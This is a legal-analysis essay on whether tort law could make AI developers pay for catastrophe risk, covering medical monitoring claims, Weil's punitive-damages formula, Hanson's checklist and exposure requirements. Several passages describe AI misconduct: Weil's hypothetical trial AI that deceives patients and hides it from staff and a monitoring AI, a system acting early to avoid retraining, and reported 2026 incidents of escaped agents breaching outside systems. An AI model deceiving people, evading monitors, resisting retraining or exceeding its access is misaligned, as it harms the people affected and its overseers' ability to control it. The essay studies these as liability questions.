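When the U.S. Supreme Court compared Buckley's checkups with the settlements of asbestos victims, it was applying a principle that legal scholars call "the worst should go first". Geistfeld, who defends monitoring claims, explains why the principle matters. A serious injury harms more people than the one who suffers it. One study estimated that each COVID-19 death in the United States left about nine close relatives grieving. Geistfeld estimates that, including people who lose money, there are at least ten other potential claimants for every badly injured person. If all of them could sue, an ordinary defendant would often run out of money. Bankruptcy law would not protect the injured, because it pays secured lenders first and then pays all tort victims the same fraction of their claims from what remains. Courts therefore protect the injured earlier, by refusing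 most claims from people without a physical injury.

According to Geistfeld, judges set this limit for a whole category of cases, based on what an ordinary defendant could pay rather than on the particular defendant's wealth, so a developer worth hundreds of billions could invoke it too. He replies that preventing an irreparable injury is better than paying for it, which answers much of the objection for cancer screening. For AI, the objection's strength depends on how many people the catastrophe kills.

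If fifty people died, a large developer could pay their families in full even after spending $50 million on inspections. If a million people died, a company with $500 billion could pay each family $500,000, or $499,950 if it had funded the inspections. If it had instead divided the $500 billion among the 8 billion people at risk before the event, each would have received $62.50 and nothing would be left for the families of the dead. So the need to compensate the injured first is a strong reason to refuse cash payments for exposure to risk, but only a weak reason to refuse inspections.

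Extinction would leave nobody for the principle to protect. Geistfeld points out that courts already drop the injury rule where no injured person is competing for the money. If an undertaker mishandles a body, for example, the family can recover for distress alone. An extinction claim would fit that exception, although no court has considered one.

People already hurt by the same company's products have the best claim to priority. In 2023, members of the American Law Institute voted down an amendment that would have ruled out monitoring liability that posed a "significant risk" to recovery by the presently injured. A $50 million programme would not come close to posing that risk at a company worth $500 billion, but it might at a small developer.

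### Whether a risk harms anyone

Philosophers of law disagree about whether a risk is a harm, though Burke took it as settled that it is not. Suppose a factory's fumes give each of 1,000 people a 1 percent chance of cancer, and ten fall ill. The other 990 are as healthy as they would have been without the factory. Stephen Perry has argued that risk is not in itself a harm, and he stresses that a figure like 1 percent describes a group. If a person's body was never going to develop the cancer, the percentage reflects other people's ignorance about her, not something that has happened to her.

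In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein gives the leading reply, arguing that people have an interest in not being at risk and that raising someone's risk sets back that interest whatever happens later. Almost anyone would pay to avoid the fumes before knowing who would fall ill, which supports her view. A defender of Perry's view can answer that this shows only that people have good reason to avoid risks, not that the 990 are worse off at the end.

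In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek replies differently, arguing that imposing a risk takes away safe options. If someone buries a mine on one of two paths across a field, a walker who happens to take the other path has still lost a safe option.

The AI case strengthens both Perry's argument and Oberdiek's. Factory fumes that raise 1,000 people's risk will probably make some of them ill. An extinction happens to everyone or to no one, so on Perry's view, a developer whose carelessness adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction almost certainly harms nobody. Oberdiek's argument fits extinction better than it fits fumes, because people can move away from a factory but cannot escape an extinction. But he is mainly explaining why imposing a risk is wrong, and Holmes's point was that tort law does not compensate people for wrongs as such, so a judge could agree with Oberdiek and still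 dismiss the suit. Most monitoring plaintiffs can avoid this dispute because they have a medical bill. An AI plaintiff has none, and so needs a judge to accept something like Finkelstein's view.

### Judges, juries and a whole technology

Some courts have refused monitoring claims because they thought the decision belonged to legislators. In *Henry v. Dow Chemical* (2005), a case about dioxin, the Michigan Supreme Court reasoned that everyone is exposed to many chemicals every day, so someone would have to decide which exposures justify monitoring, and the legislature was better suited to do that. The judges also doubted that courts had the expertise to run a programme that depended on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Schwartz and Appel say a court would have to settle, among other things, who qualifies, which tests to use and how often, and whether the benefits outweigh the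 false alarms.

They cite two states as warnings. West Virginia's high court allowed monitoring claims in 1999, over a dissent warning that almost every West Virginian could now sue. Thousands did, and one class of about 8,500 people won $130 million, or roughly $15,300 each. The suits became less attractive after the court ruled out punitive damages. Louisiana's high court allowed the claims in 1998, and the legislature promptly overrode the decision. Geistfeld reviews the national record and finds no flood of suits. Both descriptions are fair, because the claimants numbered in the thousands, not the tens of millions Breyer had feared. But those claimants could point to a particular product or pollutant that they had encountered and most other people had not. An AI claim on behalf of everyone would lack that limit.

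Defenders of tort claims reply that a jury can decide whether one company left out a precaution that a careful company would have taken, without the court having to write rules for an industry. Juries already do this with surgeons and aircraft makers, after hearing experts from both sides. Ginsburg argued in *Buckley* that juries routinely answer questions with no certain answer, such as whether a product caused a disease or what someone's future care will cost. In her view, disagreement among doctors about the best test was no reason to deny the claim. If legislators dislike the result, they can change the law, as Louisiana's legislature did.

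This reply is convincing for damages after an injury, when the jury looks back at one company's conduct and sets a sum. It is less convincing for monitoring, because somebody has to decide what the continuing programme covers. A judge could leave that to AI specialists, much as the court in the Lockheed case left the choice of further tests to a panel of experts. But both sides in that case already agreed that most of the children needed examinations, so the judge had only to decide who should pay and how. If experts for an AI company and for its critics disagreed about what an inspector should look for, the judge would have to choose between them, and the choice would in effect set a safety standard for that company.

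## The argument for waiting for a smaller harm and then charging for the larger risk

Gabriel Weil would leave the risk-exposure torts as they are. He would wait until an AI system injures someone in a way any court recognises, and then make the developer pay for both the injury and the risk of catastrophe it created.

Weil's standard example is a clinical trial. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines a company that puts an AI system in charge of testing a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it tricks and pressures people into joining, and hides this from the staff and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in total. If the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss from that risk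 is $2 billion. Weil would divide this among the patients as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

### Where present law falls short

Under present law the patients would have trouble proving fault, and if they won they would probably recover only their own losses.

In a negligence suit, the patients would have to name the precaution that the company skipped. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil compares this to a car accident case. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether he needed an SUV when a small car would have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI developers. If nobody knows how to make the system safe, the patients may have no standard precaution to name. Product liability law would not help much,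 because its usual test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

He would therefore extend the doctrine on unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, to the training and release of advanced AI. He thinks courts could do this with little change to the law, but doubts that they will. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) add in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts usually refuse to apply the doctrine to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. That would matter most for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, since a developer that runs a model on its own servers has not handed it over.

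The other gap is in how much a company can pay. In an AXRP interview, Weil said he understood that liability policies top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, the figure that US regulators use, that covers about a thousand deaths. His paper had put the insurable limit at $1 trillion, but in the interview he said he would start low and let a company raise the limit by showing that it can buy more cover. Ordinary damages would address risks below the limit, and punitive damages would address those above it.

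He borrows the justification from two economists of law, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued that punitive damages should make up for the wrongdoers who escape liability. If victims sue only one time in ten, the company that is sued should pay ten times the harm, because otherwise companies would pay for only a tenth of the harm they cause. Nobody could sue after extinction, so courts would have to impose the whole charge in earlier cases.

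### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the punitive award to one plaintiff, S, as

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from all the catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the company trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
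- CT is the total compensable harm to expect from the system.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophe risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far preventing that injury would also prevent a catastrophe. If a precaution that halves the expected injury also halves the catastrophe risk, EP is 1. If it cuts the catastrophe risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

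The elasticities concentrate punitive damages on the accidents that reveal something about the larger danger. Suppose the clinical trial system might deceive patients or might confuse two units and give a wrong dose, and the expected cost of each is $1 million. Measures against deception reduce the catastrophe risk in proportion, so the elasticity is 1. Preventing unit errors does not reduce that risk, so the elasticity is 0, and the average is 0.5. The multiplier is then 2 for deceived patients and 0 for misdosed patients, so the company cannot reduce its expected punitive damages by preventing unit errors.

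Weil defines CT as the harm to expect from the system, but when he explains how to estimate it, he uses the harm the system actually did. The difference can change an award tenfold. The clinical trial example gives the patients a total of $2 billion, which is right only if the disaster was certain. If it had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the expected harm was $1 million rather than $10 million, and the total award should be $20 billion. The company pays nothing in the nine cases out of ten without a disaster, so only the $20 billion award makes its average bill equal to the risk it took.

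### Robin Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a cruder formula in *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He argued that because the feared scenario is so specific, there should be many near misses for every disaster, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and gets caught, or tries to seize control and fails. Heavier penalties for closer misses would give owners a reason to prevent the disaster too.

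Hanson's formula for damages is (M + H) × F^n, where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are constants that lawmakers would choose, and n is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system improved itself, acted as an agent, worked across a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, and stole property, and that its owners monitored it negligently.

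If M is $10 million and F is 10, the clinical trial would cost the company $2 billion with two conditions present and $20 billion with three. A jury unsure whether the owners' monitoring had been negligent would therefore be deciding whether to add $18 billion. On AXRP, Weil objects that several of the conditions come in degrees and that Hanson gives them all equal weight. But a jury using the checklist would not have to estimate the probability of human extinction. Weil agrees that a formula with inputs juries could easily estimate would be valuable, and that a legislature could require juries to follow it, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

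### An award of $810 billion

In the interview, Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 100 expected deaths from the smaller catastrophe and 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million per life, the 8,100 expected deaths come to $81 billion.

If only one kind of compensable accident could come first, and it had a 1 in 10 chance of occurring, the developer would have to pay $810 billion in that case for its average bill to be $81 billion.

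A developer worth $500 billion could not pay the award, and a $10 billion insurance policy would cover about an eightieth of it. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose raising cover from investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They estimate that five large developers could start with $350 million to $500 million of cover between them, and that the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is less than 1 percent of the award. The punitive damages were supposed to solve the problem that a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, but adding them to the compensation for a smaller accident produces an award that it cannot pay either.

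The award would still deter a developer, but not in proportion to the risk. With a 1 in 10 chance of losing $500 billion, its expected bill is $50 billion, not $81 billion. On these figures, a court could charge the company in full only for an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 1.6 million. AXRP quotes Weil as expecting near misses in which a reasonable person would have put the risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $80 trillion, 160 times what the company has, so it could not cover the loss even if the accident was certain to happen. An award would bankrupt the company at either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, so the threat of one gives it no reason to reduce the risk from the first to the second. Weil accepts that an award for a 50 percent risk would be too large to collect, but so would awards for much smaller risks. He would also make developers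 buy insurance that increases with the dangers of their models, which only a legislature could require.

Wrongful death law is another weak point. In nearly every state, it compensates relatives for what they lost but does not count what life was worth to the person who died. Applied literally, it would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, since nobody would be left to grieve or lose an income. Weil doubts any court would go that far, but he thinks juries would undervalue deaths unless the statutes changed.

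### What an injured plaintiff changes

The patients in the clinical trial would avoid the obstacles that stopped Michael Buckley and the Chicago residents. They have a present injury, so they need not show exposure to a hazardous substance or argue that a risk is itself a harm. A court could also handle claims from a hundred patients far more easily than claims from eight billion people at risk.

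The Illinois rule that lets a person with a broken wrist also recover for the risk of a later head problem is a distant precedent. But the rule covers only a risk to the plaintiff, while Weil would award the patients damages for a risk to everybody.

The catastrophe risk still has to be estimated, but to set punitive damages rather than to establish the claim. A plaintiff who cannot prove a significant increase in risk under *Redland* loses her whole claim, whereas the clinical trial patients would lose only the punitive damages if they could not prove the catastrophe risk, and would keep their $100,000 each. They also do not have to show that the probability passes a threshold, because even a 1 in a million chance counts once it is multiplied by the size of the loss. But they need a much more exact estimate. A judge in a monitoring case can decide that a risk is large enough to justify tests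 without choosing a number, whereas if Weil's jury gets the probability wrong by a factor of ten, the award is wrong by the same factor. How well anyone can estimate such probabilities is also disputed.

The patients would also get far more than they lost. A company that paid billions to a hundred people might have nothing left for others injured by the same system who sued later, the outcome the injury rule exists to prevent. Weil suggests diverting some of the money to an AI safety fund, and Hanson says in a later note on Overcoming Bias that most of it should go to a much wider group than the victims.

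### Malice, recklessness and due process

US courts award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, which are much worse than ordinary carelessness. The clinical trial company apparently believed its system was safe, so the patients probably could not prove either. They would not have to prove fault under strict liability, but many judges would find it odd to punish a company that might have done nothing wrong.

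Weil replies that the state-of-mind requirement makes no sense if the point is deterrence, because whether ordinary damages are too small to deter a company depends on the size of the risk and the chance of a lawsuit, not on the company's state of mind. Judges who see punitive damages mainly as a way to express disapproval have no reason to accept this argument. Polinsky and Shavell made the deterrence argument long ago, and courts have not adopted it. Weil does not expect courts to be more receptive to him and thinks state legislatures are the likelier route. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover uninsurable catastrophic risks.

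Some plaintiffs might be able to prove recklessness under present law. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model deceives people, and the company releases it anyway after a quick fix that its engineers do not trust. No court has ruled on such facts, but the conduct resembles what courts call recklessness. But a company can avoid creating such evidence by not running the tests. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that even ordinary negligence law could discourage developers from investigating and recording the risks of their models. Weil's rule would weaken that incentive because it would measure the risk by what the developer should have known as well as what it knew.

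The US Constitution's due process guarantee is a harder obstacle, because a state legislature cannot change it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The clinical trial award is 200 times the patients' losses. If the accident in the $810 billion example had done $10 million of harm, the award would be 81,000 times the harm. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would kill falls into that group.

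The best precedent on Weil's side is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million award on actual damages of only $19,000. The main opinion took into account how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the potential loss that mattered was mainly the plaintiff's. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, considers Weil's use of punitive damages unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional. Weil answers on AXRP that a statute passed in advance would give companies fair warning, and that fair warning is much of what the Court cares about. That is a good reply to the objection about ratios, but it does not address the rule against punishing injuries to outsiders. Trout's alternative, which does not depend on a jury punishing anyone, is a fee that the government would charge each developer before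 it trains a large model, based on surveys of experts about the risk.

### Catastrophes with no smaller accident first

Trout also doubts that courts could find enough smaller harms related to the catastrophic ones. At least one good candidate has appeared since he wrote that. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked an outside platform, whose owner could presumably show a present injury in the cost of repairs. A court using Weil's formula would then ask how much the measures that would have contained those agents would also reduce the risk of a worse loss of control, and they could well reduce it a good deal.

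Other routes to catastrophe may give no such warning. If someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen and the police arrest him before he releases it, he has injured nobody, so nobody can sue. If he succeeds, the first injury may be the pandemic. An AI system with dangerous goals might also behave well until it is powerful enough to get away with misbehaving. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his mechanism fails where smaller accidents are unlikely. In the interview he gives a reason why some systems might act too early. If a system waits, its developers may retrain it and change its goals, so it may prefer a poor chance now to none later.

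If developers expect the accidents and expect to pay for them, they have a reason to be careful from the start, even if the accidents never happen. But the same expectation gives them a reason to prevent the accidents without reducing the catastrophe risk, and Weil considers this a real danger. In the interview he describes a developer whose tests suggest that a new model is misaligned. The developer could train away the behaviour that the tests found, which is cheap but would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. It could also retrain from an earlier version, or wait, perhaps for a long time, until researchers have better tools.

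The formula is meant to ensure that a developer gains nothing by preventing the smaller accident without reducing the catastrophe risk. Suppose a quick patch halves the chance of the compensable accident, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, and leaves the catastrophe risk at $81 billion. The award doubles to $1.62 trillion, so the developer's expected payment, in theory, remains $81 billion. But a developer with only $500 billion can lose no more than that in either case. Its expected payment falls from $50 billion to $25 billion, so the patch saves it $25 billion while the catastrophe risk stays the same. A patch like this saves the developer money whenever the award is more than it could pay, and for extinction risks the award nearly always would be.

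A company's limited ability to pay also undermines one of Weil's answers about juries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and Trout expects their estimates of the link between small and large harms to be ad hoc. He thinks a company might get more for its money from good lawyers than from safety work. Weil says on AXRP that noisy estimates are fine if juries do not lean consistently one way. This is true as long as the company can pay every award. Suppose the right award is $400 billion, and half of all juries award nothing while the other half award $800 billion. The average award is correct, but a company worth $500 billion pays only $250 billion on average.

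### How much tort law should carry

In a May 2024 article, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that tort law should fill gaps until regulation arrives and support it afterwards. They saw limits to tort law besides the size of the harm. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most end in a settlement that creates no rule for the next case. The companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, so the threat of liability restrains them least. Expert witnesses may also have close ties to the companies, because the field is small.

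Weil replied in August 2024 that liability should be the main tool and regulation should fill the gaps. He answers the objection about speed by saying that a legislature can announce the rules before the first case. He relies on compulsory insurance to deal with overconfident developers, since an insurer that expects to pay has good reason to be sceptical. His most ambitious reply is that regulators also have to estimate the risk before they can decide how strict to be, and have to do it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed.

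Weil's jury has a harder task than a regulator, however. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require a $50 million inspection. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so the inspection is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1.6 billion. A regulator who thinks the true figure is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million does not need to narrow it down. The jury does, because damages would be $80 trillion at the first estimate and $80 billion at the second.

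Weil's argument is stronger for precautions beyond the obvious inspections. A regulator has to know which precautions work, and nobody knows this for the most capable systems. A developer that will pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to look for precautions that no rule yet requires, and van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability provides that incentive especially clearly. But the incentive weakens once the harm exceeds what the developer could pay, and it is weakest for extinction.

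Both sides want legislation, and Weil lists cases his approach would not reach. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and a judgment against a foreign company is hard to collect if it has few assets where the harm occurred. If a government took over the leading AI companies, it could refuse to be sued. Even if it allowed lawsuits, officials who do not answer to shareholders might not change course.

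## Whether anyone has been exposed to a known hazard

Weil's approach helps only someone whom an AI system has already injured. Anyone else who fears a catastrophe has to meet the requirements of a risk-exposure tort, starting with exposure to a known hazard. Exposure means that a particular person has had more contact with a hazard than people have in ordinary life. A known hazard is one that has already proved able to cause the kind of harm feared. In chemical cases, the hazard is usually easy to prove. Asbestos, for example, is known to cause cancer, so the lawyers argue about how much the plaintiff breathed. A plaintiff suing over the risk of an AI catastrophe would have trouble proving either exposure or a known hazard.

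### A soccer field and a beryllium plant

The *Redland* families had to show that they had been exposed to toxins from the Army's landfill. According to the federal appeals court's 1995 opinion, reproduced on the legal website Justia, the contamination lay below the surface where the children had played, and nobody had found toxins in their blood. But the Army's own expert said that no medical test could have detected the toxins found at the park, so the judges did not require that proof. The families' experts had explained how chemicals could rise through the soil and how a flooding creek could spread them over the field. The judges held that a jury could infer from this that people who had used the field for 33 hours or more had been exposed to cancer-causing chemicals. The families lost the appeal on a different element of their claim.

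The federal judges required exposure "beyond what would normally be encountered by a person in everyday life", but it could be indirect. New Jersey's high court had rejected the claim of a woman who breathed asbestos while washing her husband's work clothes, partly because nobody could measure her dose, but the federal judges expected Pennsylvania to be more generous. Plaintiffs still needed to have had some contact with the hazard. The trial judge had written that they may guess at the amount of an exposure or its future effects, but not at whether it happened, and the appeals court disagreed only with his reading of the evidence.

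Other states have different requirements. A plaintiff in West Virginia must have been significantly exposed "relative to the general population", according to an opinion posted by the West Virginia Judiciary (2023). Massachusetts requires a physical change in the body. Justia's summary of *Genereux v. Raytheon Co* (2014), a federal appeal under Massachusetts law, says that people exposed to beryllium, a toxic metal, lost their main claim because none of them had yet developed the immune reaction that is the first sign of damage.

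Beryllium is another proven hazard that courts spend little time discussing. In a Pennsylvania case reproduced by Hall Approved, a site that publishes court opinions, a man sued over dust from a beryllium plant in Reading. The court stated that beryllium is a known hazardous substance. The plaintiff's difficulty was that he had never worked at the plant and had only lived within a mile of it for seven years.

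### Whether the hazard has to be toxic

In Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Florida, a claim about software would fail the hazardous substance requirement before a court considered whether anyone had come into contact with the hazard. Missouri's high court accepted medical monitoring claims in 2007, but Schwartz and Appel cite a federal judge in Missouri who refused a year later to extend them to ordinary product cases.

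The draft Restatement rule explicitly drops the requirement of a hazardous substance in its comments. John Beisner, a member of the Institute's governing council who opposed the rule, surveyed the states and at first found that the draft resembled the law of only Florida, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. He later pointed out that all three require a hazardous substance, and concluded that the draft matched no state's law. The published elements of the claim in those three states do include that requirement.

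Even Nevada, the one state that opponents of the rule list as extending it beyond toxic exposure, did so for patients of clinics that had used unsafe injection practices. The patients feared blood-borne viruses, which are as well proven a hazard as any chemical. The Nevada case therefore loosens the requirement of a toxic "substance", but not the requirement of a known danger to which the plaintiffs may have been exposed.

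A plaintiff suing over AI risk would get further in a state that adopted the draft rule. The rule covers exposing a person to a *risk*, so read literally, it requires no contact, and a developer that raises everyone's chance of dying has exposed everyone. The exposure requirement would then exclude almost no one, and the case would depend on whether the increase in risk is significant. *Redland* also requires the plaintiff to show contact.

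### Everyone alive, and everyone who uses a chatbot

No frontier model has had contact with everyone alive, but fallout from nuclear tests did reach everyone. By the early 1960s it had left radioactive strontium in the bones and teeth of children around the world, so the contact lasted. Whether the exposure exceeded the background level depends on the comparison group. A child born in 1963 had far more strontium in her teeth than a child born in 1950, but about as much as her classmates. West Virginia compares a plaintiff with the general population, which would defeat her claim. Pennsylvania's "normal background levels" could mean the level before the defendant acted. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a polluter could escape liability by polluting everybody.

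The better reading does not help an AI plaintiff, who cannot identify anything comparable to the strontium in the child's teeth. Most of the plaintiff's risk would disappear if all AI development stopped tomorrow, whereas the strontium would remain in the child's teeth even after her exposure ended.

Contact with a hazard matters to a court only if it is how the danger reaches the plaintiff. A smoker's risk of cancer rises with the number of cigarettes she smokes, but a person's risk of dying in an engineered pandemic does not depend on how much she uses an AI model. People who use the models for hours a day are in the same danger as neighbours who have never used one.

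Users would have a better argument about a different harm, suicide. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that courts have begun to hear the first large group of tort suits over general-purpose models, and that legislators have reacted mostly to harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly induced. If heavy use of a chatbot makes some people suicidal, the conversations themselves carry the risk, exposure varies from person to person, and a clinician could screen for the effect. The claim would closely resemble one over a dangerous drug, but it would not concern an AI catastrophe unless the deaths came in a single event.

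### People whose systems an AI agent entered

The clearest contact so far has been between AI agents and other people's computers. Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, reports that Florida's attorney general listed several such incidents in a September 2026 motion against OpenAI. The list included a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and is apparently the outside platform in the nonprofits' complaint. The other incidents included an attack on RubyGems, which distributes software packages that programmers build into their own products, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

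The owners of these systems have encountered something that most people have not, but they can sue for their repair costs under existing doctrine. People whose information was on the systems have a harder case. Courts have considered people in their position in cases about stolen data, where plaintiffs usually ask for credit monitoring, a service that watches for signs that someone is borrowing in the victim's name.

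In *Stollenwerk v. Tri-West Health Care Alliance* (2007), reproduced by Hall Approved, a federal appeals court tested a request for credit monitoring against the standard for medical monitoring. Burglars had taken a range of equipment, including servers that held customers' personal information. Two customers lost because their only proof of exposure was the burglary, and nothing suggested that the thieves wanted the data.

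An Australian patient would face the same problem with the Medicare portal. A statistics portal may hold only totals, so she would have to show that it contained data about her and that the agent had copied it. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026), the breach happened in June and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. The delay is good evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't show that any patient is worse off.

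Whether an intrusion leaves a lasting risk depends on what the agent took or left behind. Suppose an agent hides code in a hospital's network, and the code could later shut down the ventilators. Until somebody finds it, that hospital's patients run a risk that patients elsewhere do not. Code planted in a widely used software package could put the same flaw in hundreds of hospitals at once, and download records would show which ones. Of the ways AI might endanger people without yet hurting them, this is the most like a buried landfill. The flaw would be in a machine the patients depend on, not in their bodies, but heart patients with faulty valves also depend on a machine, and courts have let them sue before the valve fails.

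### People close to a near miss

Suppose a man uses an AI model to help him grow a dangerous virus, and the police raid his flat and find the flasks still sealed. His neighbours were in far more danger than anyone else in the city until the raid, but afterwards they are in no more danger than before he moved in. They are like a pedestrian whom a speeding car missed. A claim for medical monitoring would fail because a doctor would have nothing to look for.

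If one of the flasks had leaked, the neighbours would have an ordinary exposure claim, because the pathogen would be known, the affected addresses could be listed and a blood test could show exposure. The use of AI would affect only whom they could sue. A near miss is still useful to other plaintiffs as evidence that the hazard is real.

### Finished acts and acts still to come

The leaked flask and the planted code are like asbestos in that the wrongful act is over and its effect remains in a particular person or machine. When Michael Buckley left the steam tunnels, the fibres were already in his lungs, and nobody had to do anything more for him to fall ill. But most of the catastrophe risk from AI depends on things that nobody has done yet, such as a terrorist deciding to build a pathogen or a developer training a more capable model than any that exists.

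A federal appeals court relied on this difference in *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011). A hacker had got into a payroll company's system and reached the personal information of 27,000 employees at 1,900 companies. Two of them sued before anyone had misused the data, and compared themselves to plaintiffs in toxic exposure and medical device cases. Balasubramani (2012), in *Third Circuit Says Data Breach Plaintiffs Lack Standing Absent Misuse of Data*, reports that the judges rejected the comparison because an injury had already occurred in those cases, even if it was not yet apparent, whereas any loss from the hack was speculative and "dependent on the skill and intent of the hacker". The Gibbons Law Alert, a law firm's newsletter, gives the example of a defective device already in a patient's body, with a risk of failure that experts can quantify.

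*Reilly* concerns standing rather than the elements of a tort, but its reasoning closely fits the exposure requirement, and it is the best authority an AI company would have. A court that will not hear claims from people whose data a hacker has already reached is unlikely to hear claims from people who fear that an unknown person will one day misuse an AI model.

One of the judges' other reasons helps the other side. They observed that courts relax the rules where human health is at stake because money cannot repair it, while the employees feared losing only "simple cash". People who fear an AI catastrophe fear for their lives. The same court has since become more willing to hear claims that depend on a stranger's future acts. Inside Class Actions' *Data Breach and the Dark Web* (2022) reports that it revived a suit that a trial judge had dismissed based on *Reilly*. The plaintiff was a former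 employee of ExecuPharm, a drug research company. Thieves had posted her data on the dark web, a part of the internet where criminals trade such things, and had done nearly everything short of using it to steal from her.

On this reasoning, it matters how much of the sequence leading to harm is complete. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back, so only the acts of users remain. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still change it, restrict it or switch it off. If researchers showed that a published model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, people at risk would have a better argument than they have against any other kind of release. They would still lack the former employee's link to the danger, because the data on the dark web was about her and the risk from a published model is not specific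 to anyone.

A plaintiff's lawyer could fairly point out that a 1 percent chance of death is equally bad whether it depends on a cell or on a stranger's decision, and that even asbestos risk depends partly on later conduct, since smoking multiplies it. The distinction still matters because the exposure requirement also identifies whom the defendant has endangered, and a risk that depends on future acts usually leaves that open. Nobody can say today which city a terrorist would attack. Such a risk also leaves time for the police, the developer or someone else to step in, and a judge could reasonably think that the company should answer for the harm only when that chance has passed.

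The objection is strongest for extinction, because everyone would be a victim. But contact with a hazard shows both who is at risk and that the hazard already exists, and nobody has built the AI system most likely to cause extinction.

### Whether the hazard is known

Lawyers in toxic tort cases distinguish general causation (whether an agent can cause the disease at all) from specific causation (whether it caused the plaintiff's disease). A hazard is proven when general causation is established. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so nobody has shown general causation in the most direct way, by pointing to a past case.

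Plaintiffs can also use indirect evidence to prove a hazard. One of the children in the federal *Redland* appeal, Tracey Elliott, had leukaemia, and her expert drew on studies of exposed workers, children who drank contaminated well water, and animals to link it to the landfill. The Army's expert replied that chemicals of that type do not cause leukaemia, and the court left the dispute to a jury. For AI, the closest equivalent to an animal study is a company's pre-release testing of a model in conditions that resemble the feared event without the harm.

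An AI model is harder to test than a chemical, though. Ramakrishnan calls these models some of the most general-purpose technologies ever devised. Companies also replace them every few months and change their safeguards in between, whereas beryllium is the same metal in every factory. A finding that one model can help with a weapon does not automatically apply to its successor, or to the same model after the company adds a filter. But newer models are usually more capable, which suggests that a danger found in one will be at least as great in the next unless the safeguards improve.

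The evidence also differs by route. For engineered pandemics, part of the hazard is beyond dispute, since pathogens have killed millions of people without help from AI. A claimant would still have to prove that a model would help someone who could not otherwise cause a pandemic. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, but said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

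Both decisions were precautions, and in tort law a precaution is not proof of a hazard. A plaintiff must show that a hazard more likely than not exists, and a company that cannot rule one out has conceded much less. But if an expert testified for the plaintiffs that a current model would help a novice, the company would find it hard to call the idea fanciful after building safeguards against it. The evidence might then be good enough to reach a jury, as Elliott's was.

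The case for cyberattacks is stronger because each step has happened somewhere. NotPetya, malware released in 2017, spread far beyond its targets in Ukraine and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. King's College Hospital in London found that delays caused by a 2024 cyberattack on its blood-testing provider contributed to a patient's death. Neither attack needed a frontier model. But Anthropic said in April 2026 that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the 2026 incidents show that AI agents can break into systems outside their developers' control. No agent has yet been seen to do all of this in one event. An expert could still explain each step, and explaining how chemicals could get from the subsoil to the grass was enough for the Redland families.

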